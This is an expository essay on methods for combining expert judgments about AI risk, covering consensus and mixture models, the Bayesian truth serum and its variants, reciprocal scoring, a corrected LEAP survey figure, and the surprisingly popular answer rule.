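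*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes a shortcut for inferring both the camps and their answer keys from the same answers. The analyst starts with everyone in one camp, fits a single key, and finds the person whose answers correlate least with it. If that correlation is below a chosen threshold, that person's answers become the key of a new camp. Each respondent moves to the camp whose key correlates best with their answers, the analyst refits the keys, and the steps repeat until nobody falls below the threshold.

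In the panel of ten, one of the four would start the new camp. The other three would join because their answers correlate at about 0.64 with that person's and at about zero with the majority's answer key. After refitting, all ten people would have a competence of about 0.8.

The full models give probabilities of membership instead of firm assignments. Each time a person gives the first camp's answer to a disputed question, the odds that they belong to that camp are multiplied by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Questions on which the two answer keys agree don't affect the odds. Someone who gives the first camp's answer on 18 of the 20 disputed questions almost certainly belongs to it. Someone who sides with each camp ten times gets even odds. The models treat this person as an unreliable member of one camp or the other, though they may hold a view in between. Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that real people can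 follow one norm in one setting and another elsewhere.

### How many keys?

Adding answer keys can always improve the fit. With ten respondents and ten keys, each respondent would form their own camp and be rated perfectly competent, and the analyst would have learned nothing. The analyst therefore needs a criterion for how many keys to use.

Anders and colleagues first plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and look for the point after which they decline slowly in a straight line. The number of eigenvalues before that point suggests the number of keys. They then fit models with about that many keys, generate 500 artificial datasets from each, and compare the eigenvalues of the artificial and real data. They keep the smallest number of keys that reproduces the pattern in the real data. In a test on simulated answers from three camps of twenty people, a model with one key reproduced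 only the first large eigenvalue, and a model with two keys only the first two. The three-key model reproduced all of them and put all sixty people in the right camp. When four keys were allowed, the fourth camp stayed empty. In other simulations, the method recovered camps as small as six people with thirty questions, and camps of twenty-five with nine questions. These conditions were favourable because the same model had generated the data.

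In real data, the number of camps can be hard to determine. Anders and colleagues asked 66 people how important thirty habits are for good health, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The eigenvalues at first suggested two camps. The researchers settled on three, with 39, 14 and 13 members, partly because the three-camp model also reproduced how much the answers varied from question to question. The three-camp model scored 8,996.0 on the deviance information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, compared with 9,001.2 for the closest two-camp model and 9,044.3 for the one-camp model. Lower scores are better. This is fairly good evidence for more than one camp but weak evidence for a third.

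The camps make sense. The largest one gave little importance to avoiding genetically modified food or periodically "detoxifying" the body, while the two smaller ones thought both were much more important. The smaller camps disagreed with each other about animal products. A single average would have hidden these differences, and scoring everyone against a single answer key would have marked down the 27 people in the smaller camps for not sharing the majority's opinions. But the model can't determine who is right about genetically modified food.

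In a second survey, 18 students gave probabilities for thirty events, such as a major world war by 2016 or a woman winning the next US presidential election. One consensus answer key was enough to describe their responses, which means the students shared a view of the future. Anders and colleagues did not score the forecasts, so this finding has no bearing on whether that view was accurate.

Eigenvalues also don't reveal the split between two camps that rank thirty dangers in the same order when one camp gives each danger ten times the odds the other does. That difference is a constant shift in log-odds, which correlations ignore, as they do in the single-key model.

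### Schools of thought

Computer scientists ran into the same problem with the online workers they pay to label data. Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, wanted to separate careless workers from those with an unusual but reasonable reading of a task. Their method uses no answer key at all. For each task, it estimates how many other workers gave roughly the same answer as a given worker, and models the size of that group as

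group size = worker's reliability × task's clarity + noise

Workers who usually land in large groups count as reliable, and tasks whose answers form a few tight groups count as clear.

The minority scores much better this way than against a single answer key. In the panel of ten, if we group people by their answer to each question, a member of the six-person majority is in a group of 7.1 people on average, and a member of the four-person minority is in a group of 6.5. If an eleventh person joined and guessed at random, the averages would be 7.6 for the majority, 7.0 for the minority and 6.0 for the guesser, so the minority would still rank above someone who knows nothing.

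Tian and Zhu gave nine tasks to 402 workers. In some, workers had to find the images that contained a building or a computer. In two they chose the most beautiful images, and in four they counted things in a picture. Nearly everyone agreed on the count for a picture with five people. Another picture held 65 small human-shaped drawings. Most workers counted about 65, but a small group answered zero, presumably because they did not regard drawings as humans. They had read the question differently, not carelessly.

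| Correct count | Mean of all workers | Median of all workers | Mean of the five most reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 53.7 | 60 | 65 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 27 | 22.9 | 24 | 26 |

Five well-chosen workers beat the full group of 402, although the median was right on two of the four pictures. The mean for the third picture is too high mostly because one person answered 725.

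A rival method that starts from a random guess usually gave almost the same answers as Tian and Zhu's. From an unlucky start, however, it relied on the workers who had answered zero, and its estimate for the picture with 27 apples fell from 26 to 24. Tian and Zhu's method can't make this mistake because it always favors the larger group, but it would favor that group even if it were wrong. Tian and Zhu accept that their assumption fails when a task is so hard that most workers are misled in the same direction. They consider it a mild assumption in crowdsourcing, where one has to trust the majority to some extent anyway, and that seems fair for counting drawings.

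### Camps in perceived risk

Mixture models like those Anders and colleagues built learn nothing about one question from the answers to another, so even after a panel has rated a hundred hazards, they cannot predict its ratings of a new one. Gürkan and Suchow address this by describing each hazard with 300 numbers from a neural network trained on text, which gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. Each camp's key is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights specific to that camp. The number of camps is not fixed in advance, and the model can add one whenever the answers seem to require it, up to a cap.

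The test used forty sets of ratings, three of them about how risky people think things are. The model learned from four fifths of the items in each set and predicted the ratings of the rest. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each version of the model explained.

| What people rated | Number of items | One key | Several keys | Camps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 125 | 33% | 36% | 4 |
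| Daily activities | 125 | 26% | 32% | 2 |
| Risks that participants had listed themselves | 200 | 47% | 50% | 3 |

The original consensus model, which cannot predict an item nobody has rated, explained between 0 and 4%. So most of the improvement came from describing the hazards with the neural network, and allowing for camps added a few percentage points. For technologies and daily activities, over two thirds of the respondents belonged to one camp. The majority was weaker for the risks that participants had listed themselves.

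Gürkan and Suchow stress that a single key was not the best description of any of the forty sets. But some of the extra camps are tiny. For ratings of how old a face looks, the model found two camps but put almost everyone in one of them. With 19 experts rating the healthiness of food, it again found two, and the second key did not improve the predictions. A model that can add camps may add one for a few unusual raters.

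The number of camps also depends on which other differences between people the model allows. The full model produced six or seven camps from ratings of how effective various leaders are. When the researchers removed differences in how much of the scale people use, it produced one camp and explained 31% of the variation instead of 35%. When they removed differences in competence, it produced ten. Anyone reporting that a panel has three camps should therefore also report how the number changes under other reasonable assumptions.

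Gürkan and Suchow left out subjects they considered fully objective. Their model is for matters such as humour or whether a face looks trustworthy, where a group's shared opinion partly determines the right answer, and two groups can both be right by their own standards. A technology either will or won't cause a catastrophe, so two camps that give contradictory answers cannot both be right.

### Which key matches the world?

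The answers alone cannot settle this, however many there are. The simplest case is a single key on true-false questions. Write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. Let *x* be the answer that person *i* gives to question *k*, *t* the entry in the key and *D* the person's competence. The probability of the answer is

(1 + *Dxt*) / 2

which is (1 + *D*)/2 when the answer matches the key and (1 − *D*)/2 when it does not. The likelihood, the probability of the whole set of answers, is the product of these terms over all people and questions. Now reverse every entry in the key, so that *t* becomes −*t*, and change the sign of every competence, so that *D* becomes −*D*. The product *Dxt* does not change, so neither does any term or the likelihood. This is the same swap that made no difference to the votes of Ana, Ben and Cara. A thousand more questions would not rule it out, since the two likelihoods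 are equal for every possible set of answers.

*Consensus Modeling*, a statistics tutorial, shows that with *K* unordered categories, there are *K*! ways to relabel the truth and adjust the raters' error rates to match, all with the same likelihood. There are 2 ways for true-false questions and 120 for five categories. When the tutorial fits such a model to 100 items rated by five simulated reviewers, with no assumptions about their accuracy, separate runs of the fitting procedure reach different solutions, apparently for this reason.

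People who are consistently wrong are still useful to anyone who knows they are wrong. *Dense Limit of the Dawid-Skene Model for Crowdsourcing and Regions of Sub-optimality* (2018) calls raters "hammers" if their answers line up strongly with the truth or strongly against it, and "spammers" if their answers are unrelated to it. The votes alone cannot show whether a hammer is usually right or usually wrong.

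Researchers usually choose between an answer key and its reverse by making an assumption about how often raters are right. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three such assumptions, which are that every rater is right at least half the time, that the average rater is, or that one named rater is. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites evidence that paid online workers at worst answer at random, rather than favoring wrong answers. It is therefore reasonable to rule out the reversed key for most panels.

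With two camps, however, none of these assumptions is enough to determine which camp is right. If the majority's answer key is correct, the six majority experts are right on 90% of the forty questions. The four minority experts are right on 50%, because they are usually right on the twenty questions where the keys agree and usually wrong on the other twenty. The average is 74%. If the minority's key is correct, the six are right on 50% and the four on 90%, for an average of 66%. In both cases every expert is right at least half the time, so all three assumptions hold whichever camp is right.

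The single-key model chose the majority's key because that key left fewer pairs of agreeing experts unexplained. It fails to explain the agreement among the four experts in the minority, which is six pairs, whereas the minority's key would fail to explain the agreement among the six in the majority, which is fifteen. This comparison is evidence about which key is correct only if we assume that the larger camp is more likely to be right.

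A two-key model drops this assumption, and its likelihood depends only on the keys, the memberships and the competences, with no term indicating which key is true. An official who thinks the two camps equally likely to be right before seeing the answers should therefore still think so afterwards, unless they believe that something about the answers, such as how closely a camp's members agree, is a sign of knowledge.

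### Do people who know more agree more?

Many people believe, with some reason, that a camp whose members agree closely is more likely to know something, however few they are. Romney and colleagues built their theory on this link between agreement and knowledge. Suppose the four depart from their key on only 5% of the questions, while the six still depart from theirs on 10%. Any two of the four then match on 90.5% of the questions, compared with 82% for the six. By this argument, the four have the better claim to knowledge. The single-key model would still give them a competence of zero, because they form only six pairs.

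Agreement between two people is stronger evidence that they are right when people who err tend to give different answers. Suppose two people each independently have an even chance of being right. On a true-false question, they are as likely to be wrong together as right together, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. If there are ten equally tempting wrong answers, they are both right 25% of the time and choose the same wrong answer only 2.5% of the time, so an answer they share has a 91% probability of being right. Agreement is therefore strong evidence in a counting task, where few people arrive at 65 by accident. But if everyone who errs makes the same mistake, the probability drops back to 50%. People who are wrong can then agree perfectly, as the workers who answered zero did.

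Shared training produces this kind of error, as it did for the three experts who relied on one book. If the members of a camp each misremember 10% of their textbook's answers, any two of them agree on 82% of the questions, whether the book is right on 90% of them or 30%. If one such camp agrees more closely than another, it may only be because its teachers were more thorough.

Selection can create agreement even among people who know nothing about the subject. Suppose 1,000 people answer ten true-false questions by flipping coins, and a programme admits only those who answer "true" at least eight times. About 55 people get in. Any two of them give the same answer to 71% of the questions on average, from which the consensus model would infer a competence of 0.64, or 82% right answers, and an answer key in which all ten statements are true. Real applicants don't answer by flipping coins, but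 an analyst who sees only the panel still cannot tell how much of its agreement comes from how its members were selected.

In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) proves that even when opinions are correlated, a suitable voting rule reaches the right answer in a very large group if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This condition can hold even when people influence one another through a social network. It would hold approximately for a field made up of a hundred small schools with unrelated errors, because only about one pair of members in a hundred belongs to the same school. It fails for a field divided into two large camps with fixed shares. If the split is 60 to 40, 52% of all pairs belong to the same camp however large the field becomes, so the average covariance does not shrink towards zero.

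Information about which camp is right has to come from outside the experts' answers. *Consensus Modeling* suggests using items whose true state is known, or observable consequences of that state. Only disputed questions would help to choose between the camps, because a question on which their answer keys agree leaves the odds unchanged even if both camps get it right. Suppose the official believes that one camp's key is right on 80% of the disputed questions and the other's on the remaining 20%, but does not know which camp is which. Each disputed question that is settled then multiplies the odds by four in favour of the camp that got it right, so three in a row for the same camp multiply them by 64.

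## How does the Bayesian truth serum reward honest answers that cannot be checked?

Averages, consensus models and mixture models use the estimates experts report, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who works for an AI company may state a lower risk than they expect, and someone whose grant depends on AI being seen as dangerous may state a higher one. Others answer carelessly because their answer has no consequences for them.

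If the outcome will soon be clear, organisers can encourage honesty by paying people according to a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which they expect to earn the most by stating their true probability. But nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. Paying people for agreeing with the majority instead would give anyone who suspects they are in a minority a reason to lie, as Weaver and Prelec (2013) point out in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*.

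Drazen Prelec, a professor of management at MIT, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers that cannot be checked. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and estimates what share of the others will choose each answer. People earn more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

### The two parts of the score

A respondent who chooses answer *k* receives

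log(*s*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + α × Σⱼ *s*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose *k*, and *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term is the information score. The second is the prediction score, which compares the respondent's own predictions *p*ⱼ with the actual shares for every possible answer *j*. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The organisers choose a positive weight α.

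Suppose everyone on a panel predicts that 25% will answer "yes", and 40% do. A "yes" answer earns log(0.40/0.25) = +0.47, and a "no" answer earns log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Everyone's prediction score is 0.4 × log(0.25/0.40) + 0.6 × log(0.75/0.60) = −0.05. With α equal to 1, the totals are +0.42 for each "yes" respondent and −0.28 for each "no" respondent, which average to zero across the panel. With this α, the average is zero for any set of answers and predictions, so the respondents in effect compete for one another's money.

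When people's predictions differ, the geometric means for "yes" and "no" add up to less than 100%. If half the panel predicts 10% "yes" and the other half predicts 62.5%, the geometric mean is still 25% for "yes" but only 58% for "no". Answering "no" now earns +0.03.

### Why honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec explain the incentive with a survey that asks whether people have ever exaggerated the deductions on their tax returns. People who have ("rule benders") expect this to be more common than people who have not ("sticklers") do. A rule bender knows that the sticklers' low guesses will pull down the average prediction for "yes", and so expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. A stickler likewise expects "no" to be more common than predicted. Because the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted, each person expects to earn the most by answering truthfully, even if they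 know they are in a minority.

The argument depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, a pattern psychologists have found many times. In a 1977 experiment, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many other students would be willing than unwilling students did. The researchers called this the false consensus effect, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational, since one's own opinion is a sample of one.

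*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 paper, shows the size of the incentive with a numerical example. Suppose a product pleases either 80% of buyers or 10% of them, and everyone initially gives the 80% figure a 70% chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, a pleased buyer raises that chance to 95% and expects 76% of buyers to be pleased. A displeased buyer lowers it to 34% and, by coincidence, also expects 34% of buyers to be pleased. In a very large group where everyone else is honest, the two buyers' expected information scores are as follows.

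| | Answers "pleased" | Answers "displeased" |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased buyer | +0.13 | −0.33 |
| Displeased buyer | −0.79 | +0.14 |

Since a geometric mean averages logarithms, the information score is the average, over respondents, of the logarithm of the actual share divided by each respondent's prediction. Suppose the product is good and pleases 80% of buyers. The actual share divided by a displeased buyer's prediction is 0.80/0.34, or about 2.4. If that buyer learned that one other buyer was pleased, their probability that the product is good would rise by about the same factor, from 34% to 81%. An answer's score is therefore the average amount, in logarithms, by which it would raise the other respondents' probability of the truth. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains Prelec's result similarly. Since a logarithmic reward is a proper scoring rule, a respondent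 does best by answering honestly, because only the honest answer moves the others to the belief that fits the evidence.

According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), the proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, that no respondent's answer is more informative than another's, that the answers are conditionally independent, and that the group is large. The organisers do not need to know the shared prior, because the meta-predictions reveal enough about it.

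The Bayesian truth serum can reward lying when the panel is small. With three people in the product example, Prelec's formula for finite groups compares two respondents' answers at a time, leaving one other answer from which to estimate the actual share. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the formula adds one imaginary "pleased" and one imaginary "displeased", so the share is either one third or two thirds. A pleased buyer expects the prediction to be 76% in most cases, which is higher than either share, so "pleased" looks less common than predicted. Witkowski and Parkes calculate that this buyer expects a score of −0.45 for answering honestly and +0.30 for pretending to be displeased. The number of people needed for honesty to score best depends on the shared prior, which the organisers do not know.

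Even in a large group, honesty is only one of the possible equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. If everyone swapped "yes" and "no" in their answers and adjusted their predictions to match, each person would earn exactly what they earn by being honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) lists such dishonest equilibria among the scheme's drawbacks, along with its restriction to questions with fixed categories. An organiser who wanted a probability of extinction would have to offer bands, such as "below 0.1%" and "0.1% to 1%".

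The incentive also weakens when everyone already knows how opinions divide. A panellist who has just read a survey of AI researchers will predict roughly the published shares, whatever their own view. If everyone does this, the predictions match the actual shares and every answer scores about zero.

### When camps start from different assumptions

When two people share a prior and differ only in their own opinions, each expects their own opinion to be more common than the other person does, because holding an opinion raises a person's estimate of how many others hold it. Camps may not share a prior, and then people in one camp can expect their own opinion to be less common than people in the other camp do.

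Suppose the question is whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 5%. The alarmed experts feel ignored by their colleagues and predict that 30% of the panel will say "yes". The sceptics think hype has swayed the field and predict 50%. Each camp knows the other's prediction but keeps to its own. An alarmed expert expects the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" to be 43%, above the 30% she expects to give that answer. She therefore expects to score −0.36 for an honest "yes" and +0.24 for a dishonest "no". A sceptic expects to score −0.17 for an honest "no" and +0.26 for a dishonest "yes". Both camps expect to score higher by giving the other camp's answer.

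The scheme can also fail when the camps err in the usual direction. Suppose a panel has two equal camps, and the alarmed camp predicts 60% "yes" while the sceptical camp predicts 20%. One member of the alarmed camp would honestly answer "no", but he has read the same newsletters as the rest of his camp and still expects about 50% of the panel to say "yes". The geometric means of the predictions are 35% for "yes" and 57% for "no", so he expects a score of +0.37 for repeating his camp's view and −0.12 for admitting his doubts. This happens because his estimate of the panel comes mostly from his camp and hardly at all from his own opinion.

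This second failure seems to me more serious for AI risk, because an organiser would most like to hear about dissent within a camp. An analyst who fitted an answer key to each camp would then find the camps more unanimous than they are.

### Variants with weaker assumptions

Witkowski and Parkes's version for small groups works with as few as three people, but only on yes-or-no questions. To score Ana's answer, the organisers take Ben's prediction of the share of "yes" answers and move it up if Ana said "yes" or down if she said "no". The step equals the distance from Ben's prediction to the nearer end of the scale, so 34% becomes 68% or 0%. The organisers then score the adjusted figure as a forecast of Cara's answer, using a rule based on squared errors. Ben predicted without knowing Ana's opinion, so if her honest answer is "yes", moving his figure up brings it closer to what she now expects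 than moving it down does. In the three-person case where the original scheme rewarded lying, an honest "pleased" has an expected information score of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for a lie. Nobody's payment can be negative.

This version still works only if the experts share a prior. Suppose Ana is alarmed, so her honest answer is "yes", and she expects 30% of experts to answer "yes". Ben, a sceptic, predicts 50%. Answering "yes" would move Ben's prediction to 100%, and answering "no" would move it to 0%. Zero is closer to Ana's 30%, so she would expect a better score from lying.

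Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), drop the common-prior assumption by asking each person for two predictions, one before they receive some information and one after. A website might ask travellers how likely another guest is to enjoy a hotel, first when they book and again after their stay. If one traveller moves from 60% to 70% and another from 10% to 15%, both evidently had a good stay, despite starting far apart. The same method could reveal how experts in different camps interpret a new safety test of an AI system, if the organisers collected a first prediction before the experts saw the results. It does not work for opinions the experts formed years ago.

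Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, keep the meta-predictions but use them differently. A respondent receives

λ × *S* + (1 − λ) × *S̄*

where *S* is the score for the accuracy of their own prediction and *S̄* is the average prediction score of the other people who gave the same answer. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Everyone thinks their own prediction is the best one available, so everyone wants to be grouped with people who predicted the same thing. If people who share an opinion make similar predictions, the way to join them is to answer honestly. The payment applies only if every answer has at least one taker among the other respondents, and otherwise everyone in that position receives nothing. This keeps people from all hiding behind one answer.

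Respondents with the same answer can make different predictions, as long as these are closer to one another than to the predictions of people who answered differently. Some respondents can answer only the main question and receive *S̄*. The two parts can also involve something other than a prediction. For example, a firm testing a new product could let people choose a prize from a list and sometimes give them the prize chosen by someone with the same opinion of the product.

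Choice-matching solves the first of the two camp problems but not the second. The alarmed expert who expects 30% "yes" wants the prediction score of others who expected 30%, and they said "yes". If the score is minus the sum of squared errors, she expects 0 from joining them and −0.08 from joining the sceptics, who predicted 50%. The doubter in the alarmed camp still does better by hiding his doubts. He expects 50% "yes", so he expects a score of −0.02 from the members of his camp who predicted 60% and −0.18 from the sceptics who predicted 20%. Cvitanić and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction-based version may not work when people who give the same answer have very different information about how opinions are distributed.

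### Does the truth serum make people more honest?

To measure honesty directly, Weaver and Prelec gave people lists of brands, historical figures and scientific terms and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognise them was exaggerating, careless or mistaken. In the first experiment, with 133 participants, some people received 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. Others were told that a formula from an MIT professor rewards honesty, and that the top third of scorers would get $25. In the second experiment, with 117 students, the payment for each item depended directly on the information score, and the rival payment for claiming to recognise an item was 25 cents.

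| Share of items people claimed to recognise | Neither incentive | Paid to exaggerate | Truth serum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented items, first experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Invented items, second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |
| Real items, first experiment | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Real items, second experiment | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |

The truth serum cut false claims by a third to a half compared with no incentive and almost cancelled the effect of paying people to exaggerate. It barely changed answers on real items. It also penalized claims to know an invented item at every sample size from ten upwards, which is reassuring given the failure with three people.

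It is less clear why the truth serum worked. In the first experiment, the incentive depended partly on people believing a claim about an MIT professor. A third experiment, with 27 people, left out any explanation and showed people their payments after each item. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% without incentives and 13% when the truth serum was explained, and made fewer false claims as the survey went on. This suggests that people can learn from the payments, but that the explanation accounted for much of the effect. John, Loewenstein and Prelec also relied on such an explanation in 2012, when they asked researchers about questionable research practices, which people have obvious reasons to lie about. Cvitanić and colleagues call this the "intimidation method", because respondents are told that they do not need to understand the formula, and note that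 nobody knows how many believe what they are told. Frank and colleagues tested the scheme in large online experiments in 2017 and found that it improved honesty there too.

The Bayesian truth serum's formula favours honesty when most of the others are honest. In Weaver and Prelec's experiments, one group was paid only to exaggerate. Claiming to know an invented item in that group would have earned a positive information score, because more people exaggerated than the group predicted. The truth serum also had no effect on a few invented items that resemble real ones. Even with it, 54% of people claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. These people were presumably sincere, and an expert who sincerely holds a mistaken view of AI has no reason to change it under the truth serum either.

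### Predicting another group's median

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) aim for accurate forecasts as well as honest ones. They recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into separate teams and pay each person a reward that shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict its median is to work out the truth.

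Rewarding forecasters only for agreeing with each other can go wrong. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling gives 500 million. If the three earn a prize only when their forecasts match, agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one of them, Anna, always does the careful work, the others can match her only by doing it too, and 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

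Forecasters may also hold back information they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In their first study, on questions whose answers later became known, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people paid directly for accuracy, and both groups beat a third group with neither incentive. In the second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and the researchers used the results to rank the policies. The first study is good evidence that the method gets people to make an effort, but it used questions on which forecasters could expect good research to lead both teams to similar answers.

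That expectation fails when a field is divided into camps. Suppose 60% of a large pool of forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and 40% put it at 20%, and the organisers randomly assign them to two teams of a hundred. The other team's median will almost certainly be 0.12%, so an alarmed forecaster who knows how the pool is divided should write 0.12%, whatever she believes. If she thinks the two camps are equally likely to have the majority, her best answer is 10.1% when she is scored by squared distance from the other team's median, and that answer also depends on who she thinks was recruited rather than on her own estimate of the risk.

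Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained how to use the method on such questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a few months before the XPT began. They proposed pairing every question about the distant future with a question about the other team's median, which organisers could score within days. They called these scores a "silver standard", below the gold standard of actual outcomes, and advised treating the scores warily until they had been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict the truth.

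The XPT gave prizes for predicting the other participants' forecasts about 2100, and also asked people for their own. Asking for both separates what people believe from what they think others believe, which reciprocal scoring alone does not do. This allowed Karger and colleagues to find, in their 2025 paper on the tournament, that people strongly worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts.

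That error is in the direction the truth serum assumes, since people who hold a view should expect it to be more common than others do. At least for this group, it rules out the reverse case, in which alarmed experts think their view is rarer than the sceptics think it is. But under reciprocal scoring, the same error would make the worried forecasters' predictions of the median too high and lose them prizes. It is also the error one would expect from the doubter's camp, whose members get their picture of the field from people who already agree with them.

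### What 23% of a panel means

LEAP used a similar idea for one question in its first survey in 2025. The question described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's figure for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

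Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a predicted share is not a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 70% or 90%. Two people who expect 30% of panellists to choose a scenario will both answer 30%, even if one is 51% sure and the other 99% sure. If a survey asked what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted, almost any realistic answer would be close to 0% or 100%, however likely the eruption.

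The pseudonymous writer titotal worked out what a careful respondent would do. LEAP scores such answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share,

share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *p* is the respondent's probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* is the share who would choose it if it did not. With *p* at 23%, *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%, the answer is 36%. Working backwards with the same *a* and *b*, someone who answers 23% gives rapid progress a probability of only 4%. If *a* is 60% and *b* is 10%, the same 23% implies a probability of 26%. The share equals the probability only if the panel is certain to be unanimous and right.

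Unanimity is unlikely. One of the survey's authors reported that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025, while Bouchard gave it a chance of well under one in a thousand by 2030. Some respondents may also have misread the question. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he did, and titotal suspects many others did too, since the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. If so, the answers behind the 23% mix probabilities with shares, and nobody can tell which are which.

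One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, arguing that the panel's later verdict serves as the outcome. The author agreed to add a note explaining this and to make clear that the figures concerned the "best matching" scenario. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

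The institute still defended the design. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so there would be no agreed outcome for scoring answers to a direct question about rapid progress. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking a stubborn person to predict the panel's answer can be useful. If Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of his colleagues' verdict is more informative than his own. Karger also pointed out that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error did not undermine the rest of the report.

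But one answer doesn't show how much depends on Bob's view of AI and how much on his view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it, or that the panel will choose at random. So titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, then asking separately what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. The second answer gives *a*, and a matching question about slower progress would give *b*.

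## Can experts' predictions of one another show when the majority is wrong?

The truth serum rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes using the same comparison to choose the group's answer. Organisers collect answers and predictions as they do for the truth serum, then choose the surprisingly popular answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted, rather than the most popular one. The rule needs no track records or other questions, so organisers could use it for a single question such as whether the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is above 5%.

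### Philadelphia and Columbia

Prelec and colleagues asked 33 members of the MIT community whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, and those who said no also expected most people to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the share who said yes, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Most people also said yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. "Yes" was more common than predicted on that question, so the surprisingly popular answer was also the majority's.

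Giving confident people more weight would not have corrected the Philadelphia answer, because both sides were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues use a simplified model of the two questions to show why weighting by confidence can fail. In the model, each question has two possible worlds, one where "yes" is right and one where "no" is right. Everyone knows how common "yes" votes would be in each world, but not which world is real.

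| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting probability of "yes" | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting "yes" if "yes" is right | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting "yes" if "no" is right | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters and "no" voters | 67% and 83% | 67% and 83% |
| "Yes" share predicted by "yes" voters and "no" voters | 86% and 71% | 50% and 25% |
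| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical in the two columns, but the right answers differ, so no method that uses only votes and confidences can distinguish the two cases. People's predictions of one another's votes make it possible to distinguish them, because they contain information about how people would have voted if the other answer were right.

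The surprisingly popular rule also corrects for knowledge that everybody shares. In another study, 20 art professionals judged whether each of 90 artworks cost more than $30,000. They all knew that such prices are rare, so a majority vote in effect counted that knowledge twenty times. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

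### Why the rule works in theory

In a very large group of ideal respondents, the average prediction of the right answer's vote share is always lower than its actual share, unless everyone votes for it. The proof starts from the fact that people who vote for an answer think it more probable than people who vote against it do. By Bayes' rule, an answer must then get a larger share of the vote when it is right than when it is wrong. In the Philadelphia model, 33% vote "no" if "no" is right and 5% if it is wrong.

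Each respondent's prediction is an average of these two shares, weighted by how likely they think each world is. The average cannot exceed the larger share, which is the actual one. So nobody overestimates the vote for the right answer, and anyone unsure which world is actual underestimates it. "No" voters predict 29% and "yes" voters 14%, both below the actual 33%.

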